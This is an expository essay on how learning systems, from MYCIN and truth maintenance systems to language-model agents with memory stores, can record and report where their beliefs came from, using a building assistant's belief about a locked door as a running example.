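# How a learning system can explain where its beliefs came from

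## What it means to ask a learner why it believes something

A learning system, or learner, is a program that acquires or changes its beliefs through conversation, observation or training on data. A belief is a claim that the learner treats as true when it answers a question or acts, whether or not the learner is conscious. Chatbots with a memory, robots that take spoken instructions and language models trained on web text are all learners. People who rely on a learner sometimes need to know where a belief came from so that they can check it, correct it or decide how far to trust it. The obvious way to find out is to ask the learner, "Why do you believe that?" To answer, the learner must either have stored information about the belief when it learned it or be able to compute information about it now. Which of these it needs depends on what the question means, and the question can mean at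 least four things.

Suppose an office building has an assistant that answers questions from staff and visitors. On 3 March the caretaker, Ana, sends it a message: the north door is locked after six. Some weeks later, at seven in the evening, someone asks about the north door, and the assistant answers that it is locked. The person talking with it, its dialogue partner, asks why it thinks so. The building changed its opening hours this month, and nobody has told the assistant whether the change affects the north door. Each of these answers would be true:

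- Ana said so on 3 March.
- The rule is that the door is locked after six, and it is now seven.
- Without Ana's message, the assistant would have answered differently.
- The information is older than this month's change of hours.

Ana's message is the belief's *origin*, meaning the person, document, observation or inference from which the assistant first acquired it. The rule and the time on the clock are its *support*, the reasons that justify holding it now. The claim about what would have happened without the message concerns *cause*. The remark about the change of hours is an odd answer to a "why" question, since it gives a reason for doubt, but it may be the one the partner most needs, because someone deciding whether to walk round the building in the rain wants to know how far to rely on the assistant tonight.

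In the simplest version of the story, Ana's message is the belief's origin, most of its support and its main cause, so the three are easy to confuse. Small changes to the story separate them. If the assistant reads a sensor in the lock at half past six, the sensor supports the belief better than a message from March does, but Ana is still the origin. If the assistant had also read the same rule in the building's handbook, it would have given the same answer without Ana's message. The message would still be the origin, and it may still have been one of two sufficient causes. The partner's purpose can also vary while everything else stays the same. A technician tracing a wrong answer wants to know which record to delete, while Ana does not need to be told that she said it.

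### "How do you know?" and "Why do you believe?"

Ordinary English distinguishes asking why someone believes something from asking how they know it. In *Other Minds*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1946) considered how people question a plain statement of fact, such as that there is a goldfinch in the garden. They ask "How do you know?" or "Why do you believe that?", but not "Why do you know?" or "How do you believe?" Both of the usual questions can express simple curiosity. As a challenge, "How do you know?" suggests that perhaps you don't know, and a dissatisfied questioner goes on to deny that you do. "Why do you believe that?" suggests that perhaps you shouldn't believe it, and a dissatisfied questioner goes on to complain that your evidence is too weak to support a belief, without doubting that you have one.

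Austin's example is a bittern, a marsh bird with a booming call, at the bottom of someone's garden. He lists six replies to "How do you know?" Three describe how the speaker came to be in a position to know: he grew up in the fens, he heard the bird, or the keeper reported it. The other three all cite the booming and describe how he can tell it is a bittern. Austin thought that reasons for believing are normally more like symptoms and arguments, although he allowed exceptions. For example, a man who believes that someone was lying may give as a reason that he was watching that person closely.

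"Ana said so" is the same kind of answer as the keeper's report, and it answers "How do you know?" rather well. "It's after six" is a better answer to "Why do you believe that?" Austin would not have faulted the assistant for relying on Ana. On his account, people know things secondhand when they can cite an authority who was in a position to know, and they may trust what others tell them unless they have a concrete reason not to. The change of hours comes close to being such a reason, though it casts doubt only on whether Ana's message is still true, not on her honesty or competence.

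### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

The word "why" is itself ambiguous. Carl Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, distinguished why-questions that seek an explanation from why-questions that seek grounds for a belief. Someone who asks "Why is the north door locked?" assumes that the door is locked and wants to know the cause. The answer might be that Ana turned the key at six, or that the insurers require it. Someone who asks "Why should anyone believe that the north door is locked?" doesn't assume that it is locked and wants evidence. Hempel held that any adequate answer to an explanation-seeking question is also a potential answer to the matching question about grounds. For example, if Ana turned the key at six, that is a reason to believe the door is locked. The reverse doesn't hold, because a sensor reading can be excellent evidence that the door is locked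 without explaining why anyone locked it.

When a partner asks the assistant why it believes the door is locked, the question can be read in two ways. It may be about the assistant's belief, in which case the answer should include whatever produced that belief, even if it was a bad reason to hold it. Or the partner may be asking about the door, and then the assistant's history matters only as far as it is evidence of whether the door is locked.

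Philosophers usually describe this as a difference between explanatory and justifying reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* adds a third category, motivating reasons, and illustrates all three with Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. The entry also quotes the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people use a single notion of a reason to ask these different questions, so that one fact can sometimes answer several of them. The entry deals with actions, but an earlier version also applied the distinction between explaining and justifying to attitudes.

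Kurt Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II* describes two cases of belief. Bobby thinks he will meet an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so. This is a poor reason, but it is his reason for the belief. Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason *why* she has these beliefs, but it is not *her* reason for holding them. A machine can easily end up in Jessie's position. A software fault that flipped a stored value from "open" to "locked" would fully explain why the assistant believes the door is locked, but it would give nobody any reason to share that belief.

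A person can also have good justification for a claim without believing it, as Silva and Oliveira point out in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, or have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. Epistemologists call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. Keith Lehrer (1971) proposed a much-disputed test case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. A superstitious lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everybody assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads his cards and concludes that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves it. But he wants the crimes solved so strongly that the argument alone would never have convinced him, and he continues to believe it only because of his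 faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the argument gave the lawyer knowledge all the same. Alvin Goldman replied that if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer neither knows nor justifiably believes that his client is innocent.

Whoever is right about knowledge, the case shows how a self-explanation can go wrong. If someone asked the lawyer why he believed his client was innocent and he recited the argument, he would be right about the murder but wrong about why he held the belief. An account is *faithful* when it correctly describes what produced the belief or answer, which a sound justification may not do.

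There is no agreed theory of what makes a reason the one a belief is based on. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists four candidates: the reason causes the belief, it seems to the believer to be a good reason, the believer is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason, or the believer would give the reason if asked to defend the belief. If the last candidate is right, the assistant's reply when asked why it believes something goes a long way towards settling what its reason is, but if the causal one is right, the reply still has to be checked.

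### Weights, context and stores

How much of this a learner can provide depends on where it stores the belief. Assistants built on language models can store a belief in three places, which preserve very different information.

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, a word or part of a word that engineers call a token. What it computes depends on its weights, a set of numbers that often runs into the billions. During training the network receives a stretch of text and gives each possible next token a probability. The training program compares this with the token that actually came next. If the network gave the true token a probability *p*, the usual measure of error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

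new weight = old weight − (small step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

A language model is trained by repeatedly predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. It learns facts because they improve its predictions, and the facts it learns this way are its *parametric knowledge*.

If a web page about the building had been among the training texts, it would have slightly adjusted a great many weights, and later pages would have adjusted the same weights again. The final weights reflect the total of these adjustments, with no record of when each was made or who wrote the page behind it. The model may not even have a single entry for each fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that facts a model learned on one task often failed to appear on other tasks during training, and their experiments suggested that different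 tasks use different sets of parameters for the same fact. If that holds generally, a model that "believes" the door is locked may have no single stored belief for an explanation to be about.

People also sometimes cannot say where their beliefs came from. Most cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the literature on forgotten evidence. It seems harsh to call them unjustified, so a missing origin need not discredit a belief, but someone else has to trace it. For language models, researchers can use training data attribution, which estimates from outside the model which training examples caused an output.

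In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and the model works from its *context*, the text available to it while it answers, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages. It computes probabilities for the next token given everything in the context, adds a token and repeats. If Ana's message is in the context, the model can answer from it without further training and can quote it with her name and the date. But the model's working state normally disappears at the end of a request, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) notes, and a later request starts without it unless a program has saved the text.

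The presence of a text also does not prove that the model's answer came from it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore a supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports contrary evidence. When its experiments gave models a single source without first prompting them to recall the competing answer, four of the five models followed the source at least 94 per cent of the time. It also cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024), in which adding even an irrelevant passage made models disregard answers they had learned in training in more than 60 per cent of cases. The findings are probably compatible, since the way the conflicting text is written seems to make a large difference. *Three Regimes* cites 96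 per cent agreement with fluent false passages and notes that clumsy substitutions are detectable. Even when a model clearly followed its context, that does not show which part of the text influenced it, a gap that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds in the early studies of such conflicts. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, make clear that what the model says afterwards about its source is a separate matter.

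A message that arrived in March and is needed weeks later has to be stored somewhere more durable. Engineers could in principle keep every message in a longer and longer context, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this provides no storage between sessions and no way to delete entries or control who sees them. The usual solution is an external store, which can be a database, a set of text files or a graph of linked facts outside the network. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines this kind of memory by its separate units, which people and programs can inspect and edit one at a time. If the hours change, someone can correct the entry about the north door without changing anything else. Changing one fact in the weights takes further training or a delicate edit, either of which may damage other knowledge.

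However, the model cannot consult a store directly. *Memorix* (2026) describes how stored files enter the context only when the assistant reads them, while other systems search for relevant fragments at run time. A common method turns the question and each entry into lists of numbers, picks the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's, and copies their text into the context. At seven o'clock, the software finds Ana's rule in the store and places it in the context. The network then uses its weights to do the remaining processing, including working out that seven comes after six. The search can also fail, returning entries that have nothing to do with the door.

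An assistant can explain where a belief came from only if its memory store was set up to record that. The entry "north door: locked after 18:00" is enough to support tonight's answer, but it doesn't mention Ana. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* describes designs with one store for events, each with a timestamp and details, and another for general facts, each with a summary and a source. It also describes how systems distil the events into the facts. That step can easily lose a fact's origin, because the summary may keep the rule but drop the message it came from. To answer "Ana said so on 3 March", the assistant needs a *provenance record*, which stores where the belief came from and every change to it since.

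Each of the four readings of the partner's question has developed into a view of what an adequate answer is. In one view, the answer gives the reasons that support the belief. The classic example is truth maintenance systems, programs that record which beliefs depend on which others. In another view, the answer states where the system learned the belief. In a third, it states what caused the belief, and in a fourth, it is whatever answers this particular partner's question. The views differ on whether a language model can cite the training documents behind what it knows, whether its source reports (its own statements about where an answer came from) reflect how it answered, and whether any of these accounts helps people judge what to trust.

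## Accounts as chains of recorded reasons

A program that reaches its conclusions step by step can store the reason for each step and report those reasons when someone asks why it believes something. That person can then go through the steps and find the one that went wrong. The program also needs the stored reasons itself, because when a reason fails it has to find every conclusion that depended on it. This second use helps keep the explanations accurate. If the program drops a belief whenever the stored reasons for it fail, then the belief really depends on the reasons the program reports, and a mistake in them will sooner or later cause a visible mistake in what the program does. Explanations that a program makes up after the fact aren't corrected in this way.

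The idea is about fifty years old. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, reasoned with if-then rules taken from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN built a tree of its goals during each consultation, recording how it had pursued each goal and which rules had succeeded or failed. Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to move up the tree to the goal that the question served. The doctor could also type HOW to move down the tree to the grounds for something MYCIN had already established.

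In one published consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help it determine the organism's category, then prints the rule it is trying to apply and the conditions of that rule it has already established. One condition concerns how the organism responds to oxygen. When the doctor asks HOW the program established this, it prints another rule. The doctor then asks HOW it established a different condition, the result of a Gram stain, which is a standard laboratory test. MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

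Darlington (2008) cites a study in which physicians' most important requirement for a medical advice system was that it explain itself. But MYCIN's chains of reasons ended at its rules. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, rules like MYCIN's are condensed versions of underlying models of disease, and only that deeper knowledge can support them. MYCIN lacked those models, so it could show a doctor which rule it had used but not why anyone should accept the rule.

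### Truth maintenance

MYCIN's tree covered a single consultation. An assistant that keeps beliefs for weeks also has to notice when the reason for one no longer holds. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) proposed that a program record a justification for each of its beliefs. The program could then update its beliefs piecemeal when it withdrew a hypothesis, and pinpoint which assumptions supported any one of them. Doyle published the full design in 1979 as *A Truth Maintenance System*.

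Doyle's system works alongside a second program, the problem solver, which does the reasoning and reports each inference to it. The truth maintenance system keeps a network with one node for each statement, and marks a node IN if the program currently has an acceptable reason to believe the statement and OUT if it has none. A statement that is OUT need not be false. For example, "the door is locked" and "the door is open" have separate nodes, and if both are OUT, the program believes neither.

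A justification for a node consists of two lists of other nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when everything on the in-list is IN and everything on the out-list is OUT. One valid justification is enough:

node *n* is IN if and only if, for at least one of its justifications, every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT

Doyle also required that the support not be circular. A premise is a node whose justification has two empty lists, so it is always valid. The out-list lets the program reason by default, accepting a conclusion unless it has contrary information. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because learning something new can mean withdrawing a conclusion.

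Suppose the building assistant stores its beliefs about the north door like this:

| Node | In-list | Out-list | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The north door is locked after six | empty | empty | IN |
| B. It is after six | empty | empty | IN |
| C. Holiday hours apply | no justification | no justification | OUT |
| D. The north door is locked now | A, B | C | IN |
| E. Visitors should use the south entrance | D | empty | IN |

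If someone asks why the door is locked now, the assistant can follow D's justification and answer that the door is locked after six, that it is after six, and that the assistant has no reason to think holiday hours apply. The last part is useful because it shows the partner what the assistant is assuming.

Now the building manager posts a notice that today is a holiday. The problem solver gives C a justification, and C comes IN. Since C is on D's out-list, D's justification is no longer valid. D has no other, so it goes OUT, and E goes OUT after it. The assistant stops believing that the door is locked, but it doesn't conclude that the door is open. It can explain that the usual rule doesn't apply on a holiday. When the holiday ends, C goes OUT again, and D and E come back IN without anyone repeating the reasoning.

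If a sensor in the lock had given D a second justification, D would have stayed IN throughout, but its explanation would have changed from Ana's rule to the sensor reading. This is because a truth maintenance system describes a belief's support, not its origin.

Recorded justifications also help when beliefs conflict. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of how programs change their beliefs, gives the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. This person infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. A program with recorded justifications can trace the mistaken conclusion back to the three beliefs that produced it, without searching its other beliefs. Doyle called this dependency-directed backtracking. However, the justifications don't show which of the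 three beliefs is wrong.

Later theorists concentrated on that choice. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published a theory, known as AGM, of how a rational agent should change a whole body of beliefs. In its basic form, the theory leaves out the reasons for individual beliefs and relies on preferences, such as a ranking of how reluctant the agent is to give up each belief. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM offers little guidance on where the preferences should come from, and that exact revision is, in the worst case, too slow for large applications. A ranking also does little to explain a belief. It could show that the assistant would sooner give up the rule about the north door than today's date, but not the reasons for the rule.

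Johan de Kleer's assumption-based variant of truth maintenance (1986) keeps the reasons and also labels each node with every minimal set of assumptions from which it follows. Doyle's system instead maintains a single current state of belief and re-marks its nodes whenever something changes. In the door example, the assumptions might be that Ana's rule still stands (*a*), that the clock is right (*c*), that ordinary hours apply (*o*) and that the lock sensor works (*s*). If the sensor shows the bolt across, the label for "the north door is locked now" is {*a*, *c*, *o*}, {*s*}. When the program learns that it is a holiday, it rules out every set containing *o*, which leaves {*s*}. A partner can learn more from such a label than from a single chain, including whether the assistant would still believe the door was locked if Ana turned out to be wrong. However, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of *n*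 assumptions, and although most of them never appear in a label, labels can still grow exponentially.

### Harman's objection

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people don't keep track of the reasons for most of their beliefs, and that minds with limited memory shouldn't try to. He discussed experiments in which people were slow to give up a belief about themselves even after the experimenters admitted inventing the evidence for it. On his reading, they no longer connected the belief with that evidence. If people had to drop every belief they could no longer justify, they would lose most of what they know. Harman preferred a weaker rule, under which people only have to drop a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were bad.

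Doyle's system follows the strict rule, since a node without a valid justification is OUT. The memory part of Harman's objection seems weak for a machine with an external store, because a database keeps its entries and storing a link between two of them takes almost no resources. But before a program can store a link, something has to identify which earlier beliefs the new conclusion rests on. In Doyle's design, the problem solver has just made the inference, so it can report which beliefs it used. A learner that picks up beliefs from conversation or observation often has no component that can do this.

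### Tracing a robot's beliefs

Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, avoid the problem of storing chains by not storing them. Their robot keeps its rules and its beliefs, and works out the chain between them when someone asks. The robot, a Baxter, arranges objects on a table and judges whether stacks of objects are stable. It reasons in Answer Set Prolog, a logic programming language, with rules that Mota and Sridharan call axioms. Each axiom has a head, which is its conclusion, and a body, which lists its conditions. From the axioms and the robot's observations, the software computes an answer set, a consistent collection of everything the robot believes at each time step. To explain a belief, the robot goes through four steps:

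1. It selects the axioms whose head matches the belief.
2. It fills in the body of each axiom with the actual objects and checks whether the answer set supports the resulting statements.
3. For each axiom that passes, it adds a branch to a proof tree that has the belief at its root, and stores the axiom and the supporting statements there.
4. It treats those supporting statements as beliefs to explain and repeats the process until no further axiom applies.

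In one of their examples, a robot believes that an object, *ob1*, is unstable. The search finds an axiom that objects with a small base are unstable, and the answer set contains the statement that *ob1* has a small base. The robot therefore looks for a reason why *ob1* has a small base, and finds an axiom that a big object has a small base if there is a small object below it. The answer set also contains the facts that *ob2* is below *ob1*, *ob2* is small and *ob1* is big. When asked why it believes *ob1* is unstable, the robot gives these three facts. It leaves out the small base and both axioms, which the partner has to supply from common sense.

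The tree is a proof that the robot assembles afterwards, not a log of how the software found the answer set. This makes little difference in a logic program, because a belief gets into the answer set only if the program supports it. The proof therefore uses the same axioms that made the robot hold the belief. The robot also plans with those axioms. When Mota and Sridharan left out some axioms that the robot could have learned, more than half of its plans for real scenes were wrong. None of the plans were wrong after they put those axioms back.

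The robot learns missing axioms from its own surprises. If an action doesn't have an effect the robot expected, the robot may be missing a condition that makes the action impossible. An unexpected effect suggests a missing causal law. The robot then simulates the action from different starting states, recording the relevant features of each state and whether the surprise recurred. It fits a decision tree to these records, which is a branching series of tests that sorts the cases by outcome. A branch becomes a candidate axiom if it has enough cases and nearly all of them agree. The robot tests the candidates on new examples and keeps those it finds again over several rounds. The axioms it keeps still weaken over time unless the robot uses or relearns them, and it deletes any that become too weak.

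To test the learning, Mota and Sridharan removed five axioms and ran the procedure twenty times. By a strict standard, 69.2 per cent of the axioms it produced were correct, and it recovered 78.3 per cent of the missing ones. Most of the errors were axioms with a superfluous condition. Under one such axiom, the robot could let go of an object only if it wasn't holding some other, irrelevant object. If such axioms count as correct, the figures rise to 96 and 95.1 per cent.

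They then asked 400 questions about 100 plans in real scenes, and another 400 in simulated scenes, and compared the statements in each answer with those in a reference answer. For questions about beliefs, the robot retrieved exactly the right statements when it had the learned axioms, and scored between 91 and 96 per cent without them. The axioms helped more with questions about why the robot had done something. In real scenes, they raised the share of expected statements it retrieved from 65 to 94 per cent. These scores show that the tracing finds the right facts, but they don't show how much the answers help a person.

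The traces also don't show how an axiom was learned. Each node of the proof tree holds an axiom and the statements that satisfied it, but Mota and Sridharan describe no link from a learned axiom to the examples it was learned from. Suppose the building assistant had worked out the six o'clock rule from months of sensor readings. With their method, it could cite the rule and the time, but to tell the partner why it believed the rule, it would also need a record of the readings behind it.

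### Where the chain may stop

The partner could keep asking for reasons in any case. If the six o'clock rule needs a reason, so does that reason, and so on. Philosophers call this the regress of justification and have proposed three ways to deal with it. Foundationalists hold that the chain ends in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support each other as parts of a system. Infinitists accept that the chain never ends.

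Doyle's system is foundationalist, in that its chains end in premises and it doesn't accept circular support. Suppose the assistant believes that the north door is locked because visitors are using the south entrance, and also believes that they are using the south entrance because the north door is locked. If the system allowed this circle, the two beliefs would keep each other IN even after Ana withdrew her message and every other reason was gone. In a program that has to correct its mistakes, such a circle would preserve an error indefinitely. This would be a problem even if coherentism is right as a theory of knowledge, as it may be. A coherentist would say that so small a circle proves little, and that support comes from the whole web of beliefs.

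An explanation can leave the regress unsolved as long as it reaches something the partner can judge without the system's help. "You said so" is a good place for MYCIN to stop, because the doctor can remember whether it is true. When asked why it believed that one block was below another, Mota and Sridharan's robot replies that it observed this at step zero, and the partner may be able to check this against the camera image.

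A chain of reasons that ends at a premise can still hide doubt about that premise. The robot's vision software produces probabilities, but the robot treats any sufficiently probable observation as certain. It gets spatial relations wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and the partner can't tell this from "I observed it". Ana's message raises the same problem. The assistant treats her rule as a premise, and adding that she is the caretaker only supplies another premise. The assistant would help the partner more if it stored how reliable each kind of premise had been and mentioned this when a chain ended at one.

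### Recorded reasons in language-model agents

In systems built on language models, the hard part is getting the reasons recorded in the first place. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose a scheme for groups of AI agents that jointly manage computing infrastructure. Each belief is a triple

b = (φ, J, τ)

in which φ is the content, J is the set of evidence and earlier beliefs that led to it, and τ is the time at which the agent derived it. If a premise turns out to be false, the system can follow the links and prune whatever came from it. He and Yu report only preliminary simulations, and their safety argument assumes that the links are right. To produce them, the system has to pick out the part of the model's context that was causally relevant to what the agent did, which is difficult to establish for a language model.

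Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested a simpler kind of link. Their agent publishes software packages and similar objects for a user, and must not publish anything that fails verification. It can check an object with a tool, but each check has a cost, so remembering earlier results is useful. In one example, a library called grouse v2 passes verification in the first session. It depends on another object, which relies on a signing key, onyx v4. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security advisory that revokes the key, and six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent's record that grouse v2 passed was accurate when written, but the library no longer passes, and the advisory doesn't mention the library.

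The north door example has the same problem. This month's notice about opening hours doesn't mention the door, and Ana's message doesn't mention opening hours. A search of the memory for "north door" will probably find the message and miss the notice.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Tether, which records what a verdict rests on soon after the agent obtains it. That information is usually available then, often because the user has just pasted it into the chat. After each session, a language model that they call the writer reads the transcript and about ten related records, and stores the new facts and verdicts. With each verdict it lists the exact versions of the other objects that the verdict rests on. Later, before the agent reads a passing verdict, ordinary code follows these links through the entire store. If the code finds that anything upstream has failed or is unsettled,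 or finds a mention in the store of a newer version of anything upstream, it shows the agent "not established" instead of "passed", which signals that the agent has to check again. This is close to Doyle's scheme, in which a belief that loses its support goes OUT without becoming false, and Wang and colleagues cite truth maintenance as a forerunner.

Wang and colleagues evaluated Tether on FALLOUT, a benchmark that generates artificial worlds of objects that depend on each other, in software, scientific research and manufacturing. A language model plays the user and writes the chat messages without knowing what the experiment is about, and every memory system receives the same recorded conversations. The main test had 60 worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna filled every role. The researchers compared Tether with an otherwise identical memory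 that had no links, and with three existing systems. Mem0 extracts and updates separate facts, A-Mem links related notes, and Graphiti builds a graph of facts that change over time. They also tried a crude alternative that withdraws every earlier verdict as soon as anything fails.

| Memory | Failing objects published when the fault lay upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None: check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
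| Plain facts, no links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Withdraw everything after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 objects whose fault lay upstream. The rate rose from 55 per cent when the fault was one step away to 71 per cent when it was three or more. With Tether, the agent published four of the 1,364 and made 37 per cent fewer checks per request than an agent that verified everything. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent rechecked nearly everything anyway.

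These results bear on Harman's objection. Keeping the reasons took little storage or time. Each link took about 80 bytes, all the links together made up 11 per cent of the store, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. Capturing the reasons was harder. In the main test, the user stated what an object depended on in the same message that asked for its verification. In a further test, Wang and colleagues moved some of these statements to sessions of their own. The agent then published 9.4 per cent of the objects with an upstream fault when the statement came before the verification, and 22.1 per cent when it came afterwards. The writer never invented a link, but it missed many. When the statement came first, the writer had to find it among the few records it could see, and it recorded no link if the statement wasn't there. When the statement came afterwards,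 the writer had to amend a verdict it had already stored, and it often didn't. The agent published 1 failing object out of 370 where the links were complete, and 40 out of 81 where one was missing.

Tether did worse with a weaker model, even in the main test. With one of the smaller open-weight models as both writer and agent, it let through 30 per cent of the objects with an upstream fault, compared with 78 per cent for plain facts. The model missed some links and did not record some of the failures, often when the user mentioned them only in passing.

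A missing link would damage an explanation in the same way, and the partner would have trouble noticing because a chain that has lost a link looks like a shorter, complete chain. If the writer never recorded that grouse v2 depends on anything, an honest account of the stored reasons would be that it passed verification in the first session, and the user would have no reason to ask about keys.

### Reasons that the agent never sees

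Tether doesn't show its links to the agent. Wang and colleagues tried the alternative, in which the agent received the upstream records along with each verdict and had to judge whether the verdict still held. It made slightly fewer checks, but it published 2.6 per cent of the objects with an upstream fault, compared with 0.3 per cent under Tether, and its prompts were about 50 per cent longer. The agent was not very good at following chains. Even with plain facts, in 318 cases it decided from memory about something that depended on a failed object, despite having a record about that object, and in 199 of them it published anyway. Ordinary code follows the links without such lapses. Harman's advice to avoid clutter may therefore apply to a model's context, even though it hardly applies to a database.

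Hiding the links from the agent limits how well it can explain its decisions. When it decides to check grouse v2 again, it knows only that its memory shows no passing verdict. If the user asks why, the agent can repeat this, which is true but not very helpful, or it can guess. The store contains a much better answer, which is that grouse v2 depends on an object signed with a key that the user reported as revoked in session 23. The software could print this chain for the user directly. Wang and colleagues measured the links' effect on the agent's decisions, not on people who asked for reasons, so their result is no argument for hiding the links from people. Perhaps the agent could read the links after making its decision, but someone would have to test whether it retold them correctly.

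An explanation built from these links would also need careful wording. The verification tool reports whether an object passes but gives no reason. The links come from documents the user pasted, so they describe what the verdict rests on, not how the tool reached it. Tether also withdraws verdicts when nothing has failed. In the main test, it withdrew 9.6 per cent of the passing verdicts that were still correct, always because the store mentioned a newer version of something upstream. "The key has been revoked" and "there is a newer key" both lead to another check, but they mean very different things to a user. Tether recomputes its withdrawals every time and doesn't save them, so a system that had to explain a withdrawal later would also need to store the reason.

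With links of this kind, the building assistant could tell its partner at seven o'clock that it had recorded the north door as locked after six, that this assumed the old opening hours, and that the hours changed this month. But somebody would first have had to tell it that Ana's rule depended on the opening hours, and Ana had no reason to mention that in March. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FALLOUT states all its dependencies outright, and that they did not test dependencies the writer would have to infer.

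## Accounts as records of where a belief was learned

A system can record where it learned something without working out what the belief depends on. When Ana's message about the north door arrives, the assistant already has her name, the date and her exact words, so it only has to save them. On one view, an adequate answer to "Why do you believe that?" should report this origin: who said it, when, in what words, and whether the assistant was told it, observed it or inferred it.

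The best argument for this view is that the partner often knows things about the source that the assistant doesn't. Suppose the assistant replies that Ana, the caretaker, wrote on 3 March that the north door is locked after six. A partner who knows that Ana left in April, or that she only ever looked after the south side of the building, can take that into account. The date shows that the message predates this month's change of hours. The exact words can reveal a misreading, for instance if Ana had added "except on event nights" and the assistant had stored only the rule. Knowing her name also lets the partner ask her directly.

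It also helps to know how the assistant acquired the belief, because different ways of learning lead to different errors. People repeat rumours, sensors get stuck, and inferences start from false assumptions. If the assistant inferred the rule from months of door readings, the partner should look for a different kind of mistake than if Ana announced it.

### Counting the same report twice

Origins also affect how much several reports are worth together. Suppose the partner has no idea whether the door is locked, so the odds are even, or 1 to 1. Ana is right about such things 80 per cent of the time. If the door is locked, there is a 0.8 chance that she says so, and if it is open, there is a 0.2 chance that she wrongly says it is locked. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two chances:

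new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1 × 4, or 4 to 1

After Ana's report, the door is 80 per cent likely to be locked, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the building's handbook, which is also 80 per cent reliable, contains the same rule. If the handbook's author found out independently, the odds rise by another factor of four, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if the author copied the rule from Ana's message, the handbook would contain it whether or not she was right, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. An assistant that counted the copied entry as independent evidence would put the chance of error at about 6 per cent when it is really 20 per cent.

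Often nobody is sure whether one source copied another. If there is an even chance that the handbook's author copied Ana, the second factor is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 1.5, and the odds come to 6 to 1. The error from ignoring copying grows quickly with the number of copies. An assistant that counted Ana's message and four copies as five independent sources would arrive at odds of more than 1,000 to 1. It could also make the copies itself, by summarising her message and later treating the summary as further evidence.

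To avoid this, the assistant needs to know more than the immediate source of each entry. If the partner asked where it found the second rule, "the handbook" would be a true answer, but the partner would also need to know where the handbook's author got the rule.

### From the message to the answer

A provenance record with enough detail for these purposes might look like this for Ana's rule:

| Field | Entry for the north door |
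|---|---|
| Claim | The north door is locked after 18:00 |
| Source | Ana, caretaker |
| How acquired | Told, in a direct message |
| Date received | 3 March |
| Original words | "The north door is locked after six" |
| Evidence pointer | Link to the saved message |
| Source's own source | Unknown |
| Derived from | No earlier records |
| Changes | None |

For an inferred belief, "Derived from" would list the records used in the inference. After a correction, "Changes" would hold the old claim, the new one, and the date and source of the correction.

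The assistant can lose this information at every stage between receiving the message and answering the question. First, a language model extracts the rule from the conversation and may leave out Ana's name. It may also write down things that nobody said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96 per cent of the entries without being asked, and 84 per cent of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had told it. For the other 16 per cent, "you told me so" would be loosely true at best.

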